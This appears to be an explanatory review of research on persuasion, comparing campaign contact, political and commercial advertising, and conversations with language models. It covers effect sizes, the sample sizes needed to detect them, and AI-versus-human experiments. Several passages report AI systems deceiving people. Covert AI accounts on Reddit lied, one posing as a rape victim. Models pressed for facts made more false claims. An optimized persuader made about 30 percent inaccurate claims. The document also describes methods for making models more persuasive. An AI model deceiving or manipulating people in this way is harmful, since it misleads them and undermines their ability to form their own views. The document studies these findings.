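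He gives more weight to his overall impression of AI's influence in the world than to the experiments, because they are contrived and cover only a small part of what he means by persuasion. In the ones where AI beat expert humans at changing opinions, each conversation lasted 8 to 15 minutes and was about a topic chosen beforehand. The experiment that tested real donations asked for fractions of a pound, so it may be weak evidence about larger ones. He also thinks that if AI were as good as professionals at every kind of persuasion, its influence would be wider and easier to see.

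Linch also discusses evidence that points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts appear to have outperformed about 98 percent of real users. The same model reached only about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test where raters judged written arguments. The Reddit accounts lied freely, and one pretended to be a rape victim. Linch considers this more realistic than most experiments, since people who use AI to seize power will probably lie too. But the forum's members had asked for counterarguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

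An overall impression is useful for ruling out very large effects, since an AI that could sway whole electorates would be hard to miss. It is much less useful for detecting small effects or covert persuasion. It also can't show whether AI has little influence because it lacks skill or because it lacks an audience. This matters for forecasting, because a skilled AI could become powerful soon after somebody gives it an audience.

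### A modest tool that money can enlarge

A view between the two cases is that persuasion has a small effect on each person, which money, reach and testing can increase. Chen and colleagues show how this might work by estimating both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. They ran a Facebook and Instagram advertisement that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (fewer than 1 percent) wrote at least two messages. In their survey experiment, support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants was still about five percentage points higher a month after a conversation. Together, these figures imply about four new supporters for every 10,000 people who see the advertisement.

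That effect is tiny, but the same rate among 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 supporters. Advertising and payments would cost around $4 million if prices stayed the same, which is little for an American campaign. Chen and colleagues treat these supporters as votes, though their experiment measured opinions about a policy. They also assume that people who answer an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid participants, which may be too optimistic.

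One study estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on how much of each method's effect remains outside a study. The researchers assume that chatbots keep their full effect but that advertisements keep only 1 percent of theirs, the lowest guess from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median guess was 14 percent, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter, so the figures don't show that chatbots are cheaper.

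Chen and colleagues note that people's judgments of a message's persuasiveness rarely match how well it works, so testing messages helps only if the tests measure changes in opinion. Large campaigns can afford more of these tests, and more advertising once they have found a good message. If the intermediate view is right, persuasion will mostly add to the power of those who already have money or an audience, and less often give power to someone who starts with neither.

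### Where the positions part

Both sides can accept that AI wins arguments with people who have agreed to listen. They disagree about how large the effect is in ordinary life and how long it lasts, since a change of opinion may fade before anyone acts on it. Believers think persuasion is predictable enough for a persuader to learn which messages will work, while sceptics expect many failures and surprises. Sceptics also doubt that many people will give a persuader their attention, and believers reply that millions already consult AI by choice. One-sided exposure matters because persuasion that looks weak between evenly matched rivals could be strong when the audience hears only one of them. Finally, the two sides disagree about whether changing opinions would bring power, by altering who holds office, what officials do or whom people obey.

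## How much campaigning and advertising change votes and purchases

Campaigns and companies tried to persuade people on a large scale long before AI, and researchers have tested enough of these efforts to estimate their effects. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 studies in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election.

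### An average of zero

Forty of the studies came from earlier research on mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, and television and online advertisements. Most were field experiments, and the rest were natural experiments. In all of them, a real campaign had chosen which voters to contact. Kalla and Broockman combined the results in a meta-analysis, which averages many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Where they could, they used the effect on people the campaign reached, so unanswered doors don't explain the low average.

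Kalla and Broockman separated the studies by type of contest and by timing:

| Contest and timing | Average gain in vote share (percentage points) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
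| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

A gain of 0.13 points means that a campaign wins over about one in 800 of the voters it contacts in the last two months. "Zero" here means an effect too small to distinguish from none, and the data rule out an average gain much above half a point, or about one voter in 175. Inaccurate survey answers don't explain the result, because the studies that randomized whole precincts and used official vote counts found an average effect of −0.02 points. Kalla and Broockman also heard of at least five experiments with null results that nobody had written up, so the published studies may slightly overstate the effect.

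Contacting voters more than two months before a general election seemed to gain about two points at first, but the gain had disappeared where researchers measured again later. The average effect in primaries is higher but very uncertain. Kalla and Broockman call it clearly significant, yet its interval includes zero, because the seven estimates range from 0.4 to 42 points and most are noisy. The evidence is firmer for ballot measures, in which people vote on a law rather than a candidate. Of the 23 estimates, 21 are positive, although 12 of the 23 come from a single study of mailings.

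### Nine new studies of canvassing

Earlier research provided little evidence about face-to-face conversation. Across eight studies, the average effect of personal contact close to a general election was −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is compatible with anything from a loss of five points to a gain of one. The gap was serious because personal conversations are better than mail at getting people to vote and might also be better at persuading them.

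To fill this gap, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, an organisation that canvasses for candidates, on two elections in 2015 and several races in 2016. In the randomized studies, the organisation first recruited voters by mail to answer online surveys on dozens of subjects, which made it harder for them to connect the surveys with a later visit. Canvassers then knocked on their doors. Every visit began the same way, and the canvasser gave either the persuasive message or a placebo message only after the recruited voter had come to the door. This let the researchers compare the effects of the two messages among people who had opened the door. In the persuasive version, canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and described the candidates' records on it.

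The experiments that measured opinions in the last two months before the 2016 election found an average effect of −0.005 standard deviations. In an evenly divided race, that is a loss of about a quarter of a percentage point, with an interval from roughly a 2.2-point loss to a 1.7-point gain. When Kalla and Broockman added all their late studies to the earlier ones, the average effect of personal contact was a gain of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The case for a zero effect is therefore weaker for canvassing than for campaign contact in general, and a gain of one point per conversation would fit the data.

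Incompetent canvassers are an unlikely explanation. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points among the people it talked to. It raised support by six points in a special election for the Washington state legislature, though the effect had faded by the end of the campaign. In North Carolina in 2016, its visits raised turnout by nearly two points. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is that the organisation won more votes in 2016 by mobilizing supporters than it would have by using the same canvassers to persuade voters.

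### Party labels and rival information

In Zaller's model, a message can work by giving people a new consideration or by reminding them of an old one. Kalla and Broockman argue that neither works well late in a general election. Suppose a voter who usually votes Republican hears in January that the Democratic candidate for the Senate wants to lower drug prices. That may be all she knows about the race, and if a pollster calls that evening, she may say she supports the Democrat. By late October she has heard about drug prices from the news, along with the Republican's reply and the candidates' views on taxes and immigration. If a canvasser brings up drug prices again, she has already taken them into account or dismissed them.

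Voters in a general election also know which party each candidate belongs to. They can infer more from this than their grandparents could, because Americans' views on different issues now line up more closely with their party. Fewer voters agree with one party on some important issues and with the other party on the rest, so a campaign can tell fewer people that their own party's candidate is wrong about something they care about. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, and a ballot measure usually has no party name beside it, so voters have to rely on other information, which might come from a campaign.

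The experiments also address the old question of whether campaigns look weak only because they cancel each other out. A rival usually doesn't know which voters an experimenter has assigned to get a message, so replies aimed only at those voters can't explain why the measured effect is zero. Rival information could still reduce the effect, because both groups also see news reports and opposing advertisements that may make any one message less useful. The experiments measure what one more message does in that environment, and they can't show what it would do without an opposing campaign.

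A small comparison within the North Carolina study supports the theory's claim about party labels. Canvassers left flyers about two other contests, one for governor and one for a nonpartisan seat on the state supreme court. In the randomized experiment, the flyers increased support by about nine points in the court race and between three and four in the governor's race. Only the court result was statistically significant, and some people may still have had the flyer at hand when they answered the survey. Voters also tend to know less about judges than about governors, so the missing party label may not fully explain the difference.

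### When campaigns did persuade

Three studies found significant effects in the last two months of a general election, and all three involved an unusual candidate and a carefully chosen audience.

In 2008, an abortion-rights group in Oregon surveyed voters and wrote only to those who said they supported abortion rights. Many of them hadn't realised that the Republican senator did not consistently support those rights. The letters corrected this mistake and shifted their votes by about four percentage points. Most campaigns couldn't use this method on a large scale, because most voters don't answer surveys.

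In the North Carolina race for governor, the flyers attacked the Republican for supporting an unpopular law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. An early experiment suggested that the flyers won over Black voters and put off white voters. The organisation had not expected this, and removed many white voters from its list in response. The third case was the 2016 presidential race in Ohio, where canvassers talked about the economy while Hillary Clinton's own advertisements mostly dealt with the candidates' characters. The canvassers gained nearly three points among voters chosen using the results of an earlier experiment, although this estimate came from a comparison over time, not random assignment.

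Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes, since a few of so many estimates will be significant by chance. If the results are real, they suggest that campaigns can persuade voters close to a general election when those voters have overlooked something important about a candidate and the campaign can afford to identify them. Another study estimated that candidates who knocked on doors themselves gained about 21 points, but the uncertainty interval ran from almost zero to 41 points, and a candidate can visit only a limited number of homes.

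### Political advertisements

Kalla and Broockman had much less evidence on television and online advertising, where campaigns spend a lot of their money. Later studies have helped fill this gap using very different methods.

The simplest way to measure an advertisement's effect is to show it to people and ask what they think. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports 59 experiments of this kind on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they randomly assigned a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch one or two of that week's presidential campaign advertisements, or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points in the intended direction on a scale from 1 to 5. It changed the share of people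 who intended to vote for the candidate by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

One showing probably has a smaller effect on a distracted viewer at home. The advertisements worked about equally well regardless of whether they attacked or praised, who paid for them, and which party the viewer supported. They changed ratings slightly more in the general election than in the primaries, the opposite of what Kalla and Broockman's theory implies, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

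The series also shows how selective publication can exaggerate the effects of persuasion. If Coppock and colleagues had published only their few large and statistically significant results on candidate ratings, readers would have seen one advertisement that worked very well and three that backfired badly. Someone could then have built a theory to explain the difference, even though most of the variation was chance, as expected with small samples.

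Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, used actual votes from more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. They couldn't randomize the advertisements, so they tested whether a county voted differently in years when one party advertised more than the other, after allowing for anything that affected the whole state that year. In a stricter version, they compared neighbouring counties in the same state that received different television stations. Campaigns buy time for a whole television market, usually centred on a city, so conditions in one rural county at its edge are unlikely to have affected how much they advertised there.

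In a simple analysis of presidential elections, airing advertisements 100 more times than the opponent appeared to gain a candidate 0.158 points of the vote. Comparing neighbouring counties reduced the estimate to 0.018, so almost nine-tenths of the apparent effect came from something other than the advertisements, such as campaigns advertising where they were already doing well.

| Office | Gain from 100 more airings than the opponent (points of the two-party vote) | Gain from a swing between extreme disadvantage and extreme advantage |
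|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 | 1.35 |
| House of Representatives | 0.08 to 0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 | 1.5 |

The last column compares a party that is three standard deviations below its usual share of the advertising with one that is three above, which would be a very unusual gap. Even a gap that large moves a presidential vote by only half a percentage point. Each airing has a much larger effect in races that voters hear less about. Those races are also between a Democrat and a Republican, so party labels can't explain the difference. What voters already know about the candidates seems to matter too.

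Sides and colleagues also asked whether the advertisements changed minds or only brought supporters out to vote. If the advertisements mainly brought out more Democrats, one for a Democratic senator should also have helped the Democrat running for governor. The researchers found little sign of this, and no consistent link between advertising and which party's supporters voted. Most of the gain therefore probably came from persuasion.

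These findings are more compatible with Kalla and Broockman's than they might appear. An effect of a few hundredths of a point per 100 airings is far too small for an ordinary field experiment to detect, and Kalla and Broockman say many tiny effects could add up and change some elections.

### Whole campaigns

A single leaflet or phone call may be too little exposure to test fairly whether campaigning works. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, avoided this problem by randomizing who saw an entire digital campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months of 2020 on advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It targeted voters who did not strongly favour either candidate and who followed politics little or had less education. It withheld the advertisements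 from a randomly chosen comparison group and showed the others an average of 754 each.

The researchers then checked public records for almost two million people to see who had voted. The campaign changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points on average, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference of 0.7 points between the two groups was barely statistically significant, with an interval from zero to 1.4.

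This is good evidence that hundreds of online advertisements did little to change who voted. It is much weaker evidence about persuasion, the campaign's main purpose, because turnout records don't show whom people voted for. Acronym could have persuaded thousands of people to switch to Biden without changing these figures.

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports an experiment in which Meta removed all political advertisements from the feeds of some randomly chosen participants for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. People in the Facebook comparison group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, hostility between the parties, opinions of Trump, turnout or votes.

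Part of the reason may be that few of the advertisements were meant to change anyone's mind. Of the presidential advertisements on Facebook, 46 percent were requests for money and only 26 percent were meant to persuade. Both parties mostly advertised to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had already decided. The experiment is therefore a good test of what the parties did in 2020, but not of what they could have achieved by spending the same money entirely on persuading undecided voters.

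The null result is also compatible with online advertisements winning votes at less than half the price of television. Allcott and colleagues estimated that a party gained two net votes for every 100 of its own supporters who saw the advertisements, counting a voter who switches sides as two. The interval ran from −0.2 to 4.2, so the true figure could well be zero. But online advertisements are cheap, and the central estimate works out at 14 net votes for every $1,000, compared with six for television in an earlier study of presidential elections.

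### Commercial advertising

Many companies seem to spend too much on advertising, even though they should find it easier to learn what works because they advertise all year and can count what they sell. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, studied television advertising for 288 brands and found that the last dollar spent lost money for more than 80 percent of them. The whole advertising budget paid for itself at only one brand in three.

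The two figures can differ because each additional dollar of advertising tends to bring in less than the one before. For example, if a company's first $5 million of advertising earns $8 million in extra profit and its second $5 million earns $3 million, the company makes $11 million from spending $10 million. The budget as a whole is profitable, but the company would have been better off spending only the first $5 million.

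Shapiro and colleagues also found that sales responded much less to advertising than earlier research had suggested, and that many of the estimated effects were negative or indistinguishable from zero. They tested whether noisy data could explain this and concluded that it could not. An advertisement that loses money can still persuade people. It might convince a thousand people to try a new soap, even if the company earns too little from them to cover the cost of the advertisement. A political persuader might be willing to pay more per person than a soap company could afford.

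One reason companies keep buying advertising that loses money may be that most of them can't tell that it does. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) examined 25 field experiments with large American retailers and financial brokers. The experiments covered $2.8 million of online advertising, and most reached millions of customers. Yet the typical confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company with such a result might learn only that its return was between a 50% loss and a 50% gain.

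The return on advertising is hard to measure because people's spending varies enormously compared with the cost of advertising to them. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose customers spend an average of $10 during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $100. Advertising to each of them costs 20 cents, and the company keeps half of any extra sales as profit. It breaks even if the advertising raises average spending by 40 cents, or 4 percent. With a million customers in the treated group and a million in the comparison group, the company can measure the change in spending to within about 28 cents either way. That is about 14 cents of profit, or 69 percent of the cost of the advertising. If the campaign exactly breaks even, the interval for its return will run from about −69 to 69 percent, and the company won't know whether to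 double its budget or cancel it.

### How many people a test needs

Votes vary less than spending, but political effects are smaller too. The number of people a simple experiment needs in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the effect the researcher wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of meeting it if the effect is real. When each person either supports a candidate or doesn't, and the race is even, s is 0.5. For an effect of half a percentage point, d is 0.005, so:

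n = 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 ÷ 0.000025 = 156,800

The experiment needs about 157,000 people in each group, or 314,000 in total. This is four times as many as it would need to detect a one-point effect, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

Testing a real campaign would usually take more people. If only half of the treated group notice the message, the average effect falls to a quarter of a point and the test needs 627,000 people per group. Votes are secret, so researchers must either survey people or randomize whole precincts. If one person in ten answers the survey, a test that needs 314,000 answers must start with more than three million people.

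Good information from before the campaign can greatly reduce these sample sizes. If people's earlier answers account for 80 percent of the variation in how they vote, the first calculation falls to about 31,000 people per group. Kalla and Broockman collected such information by surveying people before each canvass, and their placebo visits let them leave out people who never opened the door. Even so, their late experiments in 2016 could not have detected a half-point effect.

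A local campaign may have too few voters to measure the effect of its message with a simple experiment. In a district of 300,000, the experiment would have to include everyone and withhold the message from half of them, so the candidate would give up half of whatever the message could gain. Comparing the election result with the polls doesn't settle the question either. Polls are often wrong by 1.5 percentage points, so a candidate who polled at 49 percent and finished with 50.5 can't tell from that difference whether the advertising worked.

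Researchers can also measure an effect on votes fairly well and still not know whether the advertising was worth paying for. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized digital advertisements by precinct and found a small effect on the Democratic vote share, which they regarded as reasonably precise. Allcott and colleagues converted this result to −0.4 votes per 1,000 showings, with a standard error of about 8. In their own study, 1,000 showings cost about $25, so even one extra vote per 1,000 would be a bargain, but the converted estimate is consistent with either a gain or a loss of ten votes.

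A persuader therefore often can't tell whether a campaign worked, even afterwards, and so can't improve much by trial and error. The people selling the campaign may not know either, and they have a reason to say it worked. Someone with access to hundreds of millions of people, such as the owner of a social media platform, can learn much more by running and repeating experiments large enough to detect small effects. An organisation can also learn much more if it can pool results from many elections, as Kalla and Broockman did.

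### Small effects in close races

The difficulty of detecting small effects also weakens the sceptics' case. An experiment that can't detect an effect of half a percentage point can't rule one out, and some elections are decided by less. A persuader who wants power may not care that the average effect is close to zero if a few important contests are nearly tied.

The evidence is mostly against one version of this objection, which is that the average hides large effects in opposite directions. Kalla and Broockman found that results from the last two months of general elections varied no more than expected by chance, and Coppock and colleagues found little difference between types of advertisement or viewer. Neither result rules out moderate variation. Coppock and colleagues estimated that effects on voting intentions had a standard deviation of two percentage points across experiments, so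 some advertisements may have worked noticeably better than others.

A better reason to take campaigns seriously is that small effects in the same direction can change the result of a close election. Sides and colleagues estimate that a vote costs about $365 in advertising in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a governor's race. At that rate, a presidential candidate who spent $10 million more than the opponent in one state would gain about 27,000 votes, enough to have changed the 2016 result in Nevada, Maine, Michigan, Wisconsin or New Hampshire. In a Senate race, $2 million would gain about 10,000 votes, enough to have changed several recent results.

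Those figures depend on having an advantage, and the two sides usually match each other's advertising. The campaign would also have had to know which states would be close. Even without knowing that, it could improve its odds. Suppose forecasts of a candidate's share of the vote in a two-person race are typically off by two percentage points, and that a campaign can add half a point:

| Expected share of the vote | Chance of winning without the campaign | Chance with an extra half-point |
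|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 49% | 31% | 40% |
| 47% | 7% | 11% |
| 45% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Gaining half a point raises a candidate's chance of winning an even race by ten percentage points, but it barely helps a candidate who is far behind. Presidential candidates would rarely gain half a point from television, since it would take the extreme swing in advertising that Sides and colleagues describe. Such a gain is more realistic in races for governor or attorney general, where each airing has a larger effect. A party that gained half a point in each of 20 even races could expect to win about two more of them, though it would probably never know which wins the campaign had caused.

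## How much conversations with language models change minds

In survey experiments, about ten minutes of written conversation with a language model typically moves people's agreement with a policy by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Late in a presidential race, one more advertisement or doorstep visit changes almost nobody's vote. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured opinions about policies minutes after a conversation that researchers paid people to have, rather than votes for famous candidates during a campaign.

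### How the experiments work

Participants rate their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation with a model that argues for one side. A comparison group usually chats with a model about something neutral. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 52 after the persuasive conversations and from 40 to 41 after the neutral ones. The persuasive effect is 11 points, which is the 12-point rise minus the one point that would have happened anyway, perhaps because people reconsider a question when they see it twice.

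Because researchers know each person's initial opinion, about a thousand conversations per group are enough to detect a difference of two or three points between two persuaders.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this design to compare 19 models between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants could leave after two turns and still get paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

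Some participants only read a 200-word message that a model had written. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points more than its message did, or 41 percent more, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points more, or 52 percent. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points, which is about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

Larger models were more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But how a company refines a model after this initial training could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are probably the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

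The researchers also trained models to persuade. Having a model imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations made no detectable difference. They had more success using a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models, but only 0.6 to that of commercial ones. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to nine, at least as large as that of the older GPT-4o.

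That result weakens the idea that whoever owns the largest model will have a lasting lead in persuasion. A rival could train a much smaller model on the right data and match a commercial model not trained to persuade. The lead might instead go to whoever has the best training methods or enough recorded conversations to learn from.

Giving models personal information about participants increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point, much less than many people had feared. Some models received a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age and party.

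The average effect was 10.6 points when models were told to use facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as they could. The instructions to use facts also made some models less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of all the models' claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was 62 percent with these instructions and 78 percent with others. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones, according to an article carried by The Good Men Project. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive.

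Researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and use of personal information could move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Under these conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them were inaccurate.

### Candidates, policies and advertisements

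Conversations with language models change people's views of candidates less than their views of policies. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that the conversations moved support by two or three points on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger among people who opposed the candidate at the start, and when the model discussed policies instead of personality.

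For comparison, the presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved candidate ratings by the equivalent of about 1.2 points out of 100. The chatbot's effect was therefore roughly twice that of viewing an advertisement once, though the two studies used different questions and different participants.

The same team found much larger effects in other contests. Conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than ten points. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, conversations moved opposing voters' attitudes and voting intentions by around ten points, according to a Particle News digest, *Peer-reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*.

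The Massachusetts result fits Kalla and Broockman's theory that people are easier to persuade when they have no party label to go by. The Canadian and Polish results fit it less well, because those candidates had party labels too. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew a lot about Trump and Harris, or because they were more firmly attached to their parties.

Chen, Kalla and Le compared AI with real campaign advertising in a single experiment. In August 2025, they randomly assigned Americans to watch an unrelated video, watch a 30-to-60-second video in favour of cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, or discuss the policy with one of four models. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the conversations raised it by 20.3. The conversations were clearly more persuasive, but the video had two-thirds of their effect in a minute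 or less, while the chatbot typically wrote about 600 words per conversation.

The experiment was also meant to include a video advertisement against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault meant that participants saw a blank page. Chen, Kalla and Le instead used an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the conversations, a wider gap supported by weaker evidence.

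A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models, which argued against whatever view the participant already held. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of supporters by 16.7 points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. Claude also had the largest effect and Grok the smallest on immigration and in most of the first experiment's comparisons, so some models seem to be more persuasive than others across subjects. All four models had larger effects when they argued for the more liberal position. This may be because of the models, the participants or the two policies, since the models argued for the liberal position only with people who opposed it.

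The experiment was a generous test of persuasion, since a one-minute video won over 13.5 percent of its audience, far more than real campaign advertisements do in presidential elections. If the effects of AI and advertising shrink by about the same proportion outside the study, the ratio between them is probably a better guide to what AI adds than the size of either effect.

### AI against human persuaders

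Early language models persuaded about as well as people did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, using models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The models' average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. That would be half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The results varied much more than chance would produce, and seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages, where the model couldn't reply to people's responses.

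Chen, Kalla and Le found that newer AI was more persuasive than campaign videos in nearly the same setting where an earlier study, with an older model, had found no significant difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* then tested AI against people with far more skill and better incentives. British participants discussed one of ten policies with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

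The ordinary people came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers also held a four-round tournament for 1,154 Prolific users and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted to argue about the policies on which they expected to be most persuasive. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The ordinary Prolific users could earn a £10 bonus, and everyone else competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

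| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect on agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

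The AI's own effect was about 13 or 14 points. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various groups of people.

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned to study the AI that had beaten them. They could talk with it, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but were not detectably more persuasive.

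The largest estimated effect among the 275 human persuaders was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's. Allowing for chance, the true effects of people within the same group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. Replacing any debater with an AI would have added several points to the effect, much more than choosing the best debater over an average one.

The rules made the task harder for the human persuaders. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and prevented people from typing until their partner had replied. A real campaigner could paste in prepared answers. Canvassers also couldn't use their voices or faces, and everyone was talking to strangers. A friend or family doctor might do better.

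### Why more writing persuades more

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To find out whether speed and length affected persuasion, the researchers slowed some of the AIs to the debaters' pace and shortened their messages to match.

The models didn't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted it each day. If the aim was an average of 50 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment, its target for the second half would be 40. The final averages were 55 words and 92 seconds.

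Slowing the AI reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points and erased its lead over the coached debaters, leaving an estimated difference of zero (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the slowed AI had as many turns as those with the ordinary AI, so the ordinary AI's advantage didn't come from having more turns.

The paper's explanation is that AI fits more factual claims into a conversation. The ordinary AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Participants thought the slowed AI's arguments were weaker and that they had learned less from it. Their ratings of its warmth also fell, but by about half as much. Across 13 groups of conversations, covering different models and kinds of people, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers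 could no longer detect a difference in persuasive effect between the ordinary AI and people.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found a similar pattern, in which each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The slowed AI made 25 fewer claims and its effect was 4.2 points smaller, a difference of about 0.17 points per claim. This figure may be lower because later claims add less than earlier ones.

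The 89 percent figure describes 13 averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so counting claims might be a poor way to predict how far any one person will move. The researchers also never varied the number of claims by itself. They randomized whether the AI was slowed, but slowing it changed the number of claims, the length and the speed all at once. The experiment shows that these things matter together, but not which of them are responsible.

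The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the number of claims the debaters made per conversation by about 1.6, or 54 percent, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. Either the debaters chose their claims more carefully, or they also persuaded in other ways.

Chen, Kalla and Le had a model rate 4,790 conversations for the use of ten strategies. Conversations with more sources and numbers didn't change minds any more than others did, and telling models to use information didn't make them more persuasive overall. Suggesting something concrete to do, such as signing a petition, was associated with much larger changes in opinion. The findings from the ratings are correlations too, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action once someone seems to be starting to agree.

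Even if claims do persuade, it isn't clear why. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. If a single argument is enough, a persuader who knew the listener could make that argument and leave out the rest. But the quality of the arguments would hardly matter if people were responding to the length of the list.

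Accuracy seems to matter little to listeners. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Inaccurate claims were associated with feeling well informed as strongly as accurate claims were.

### Persuasion by telephone

In May and June 2025, Ethan Busby and colleagues recruited about 4,300 American adults, asked their opinions on defence spending and aid to the poor, and had an AI call them about one of the two subjects. Dolan's *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* (2026) describes the study, whose main purpose was to compare male and female voices. The calls used GPT-4o and lasted two to three minutes. On average, they moved people towards the side the AI argued for, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Век.

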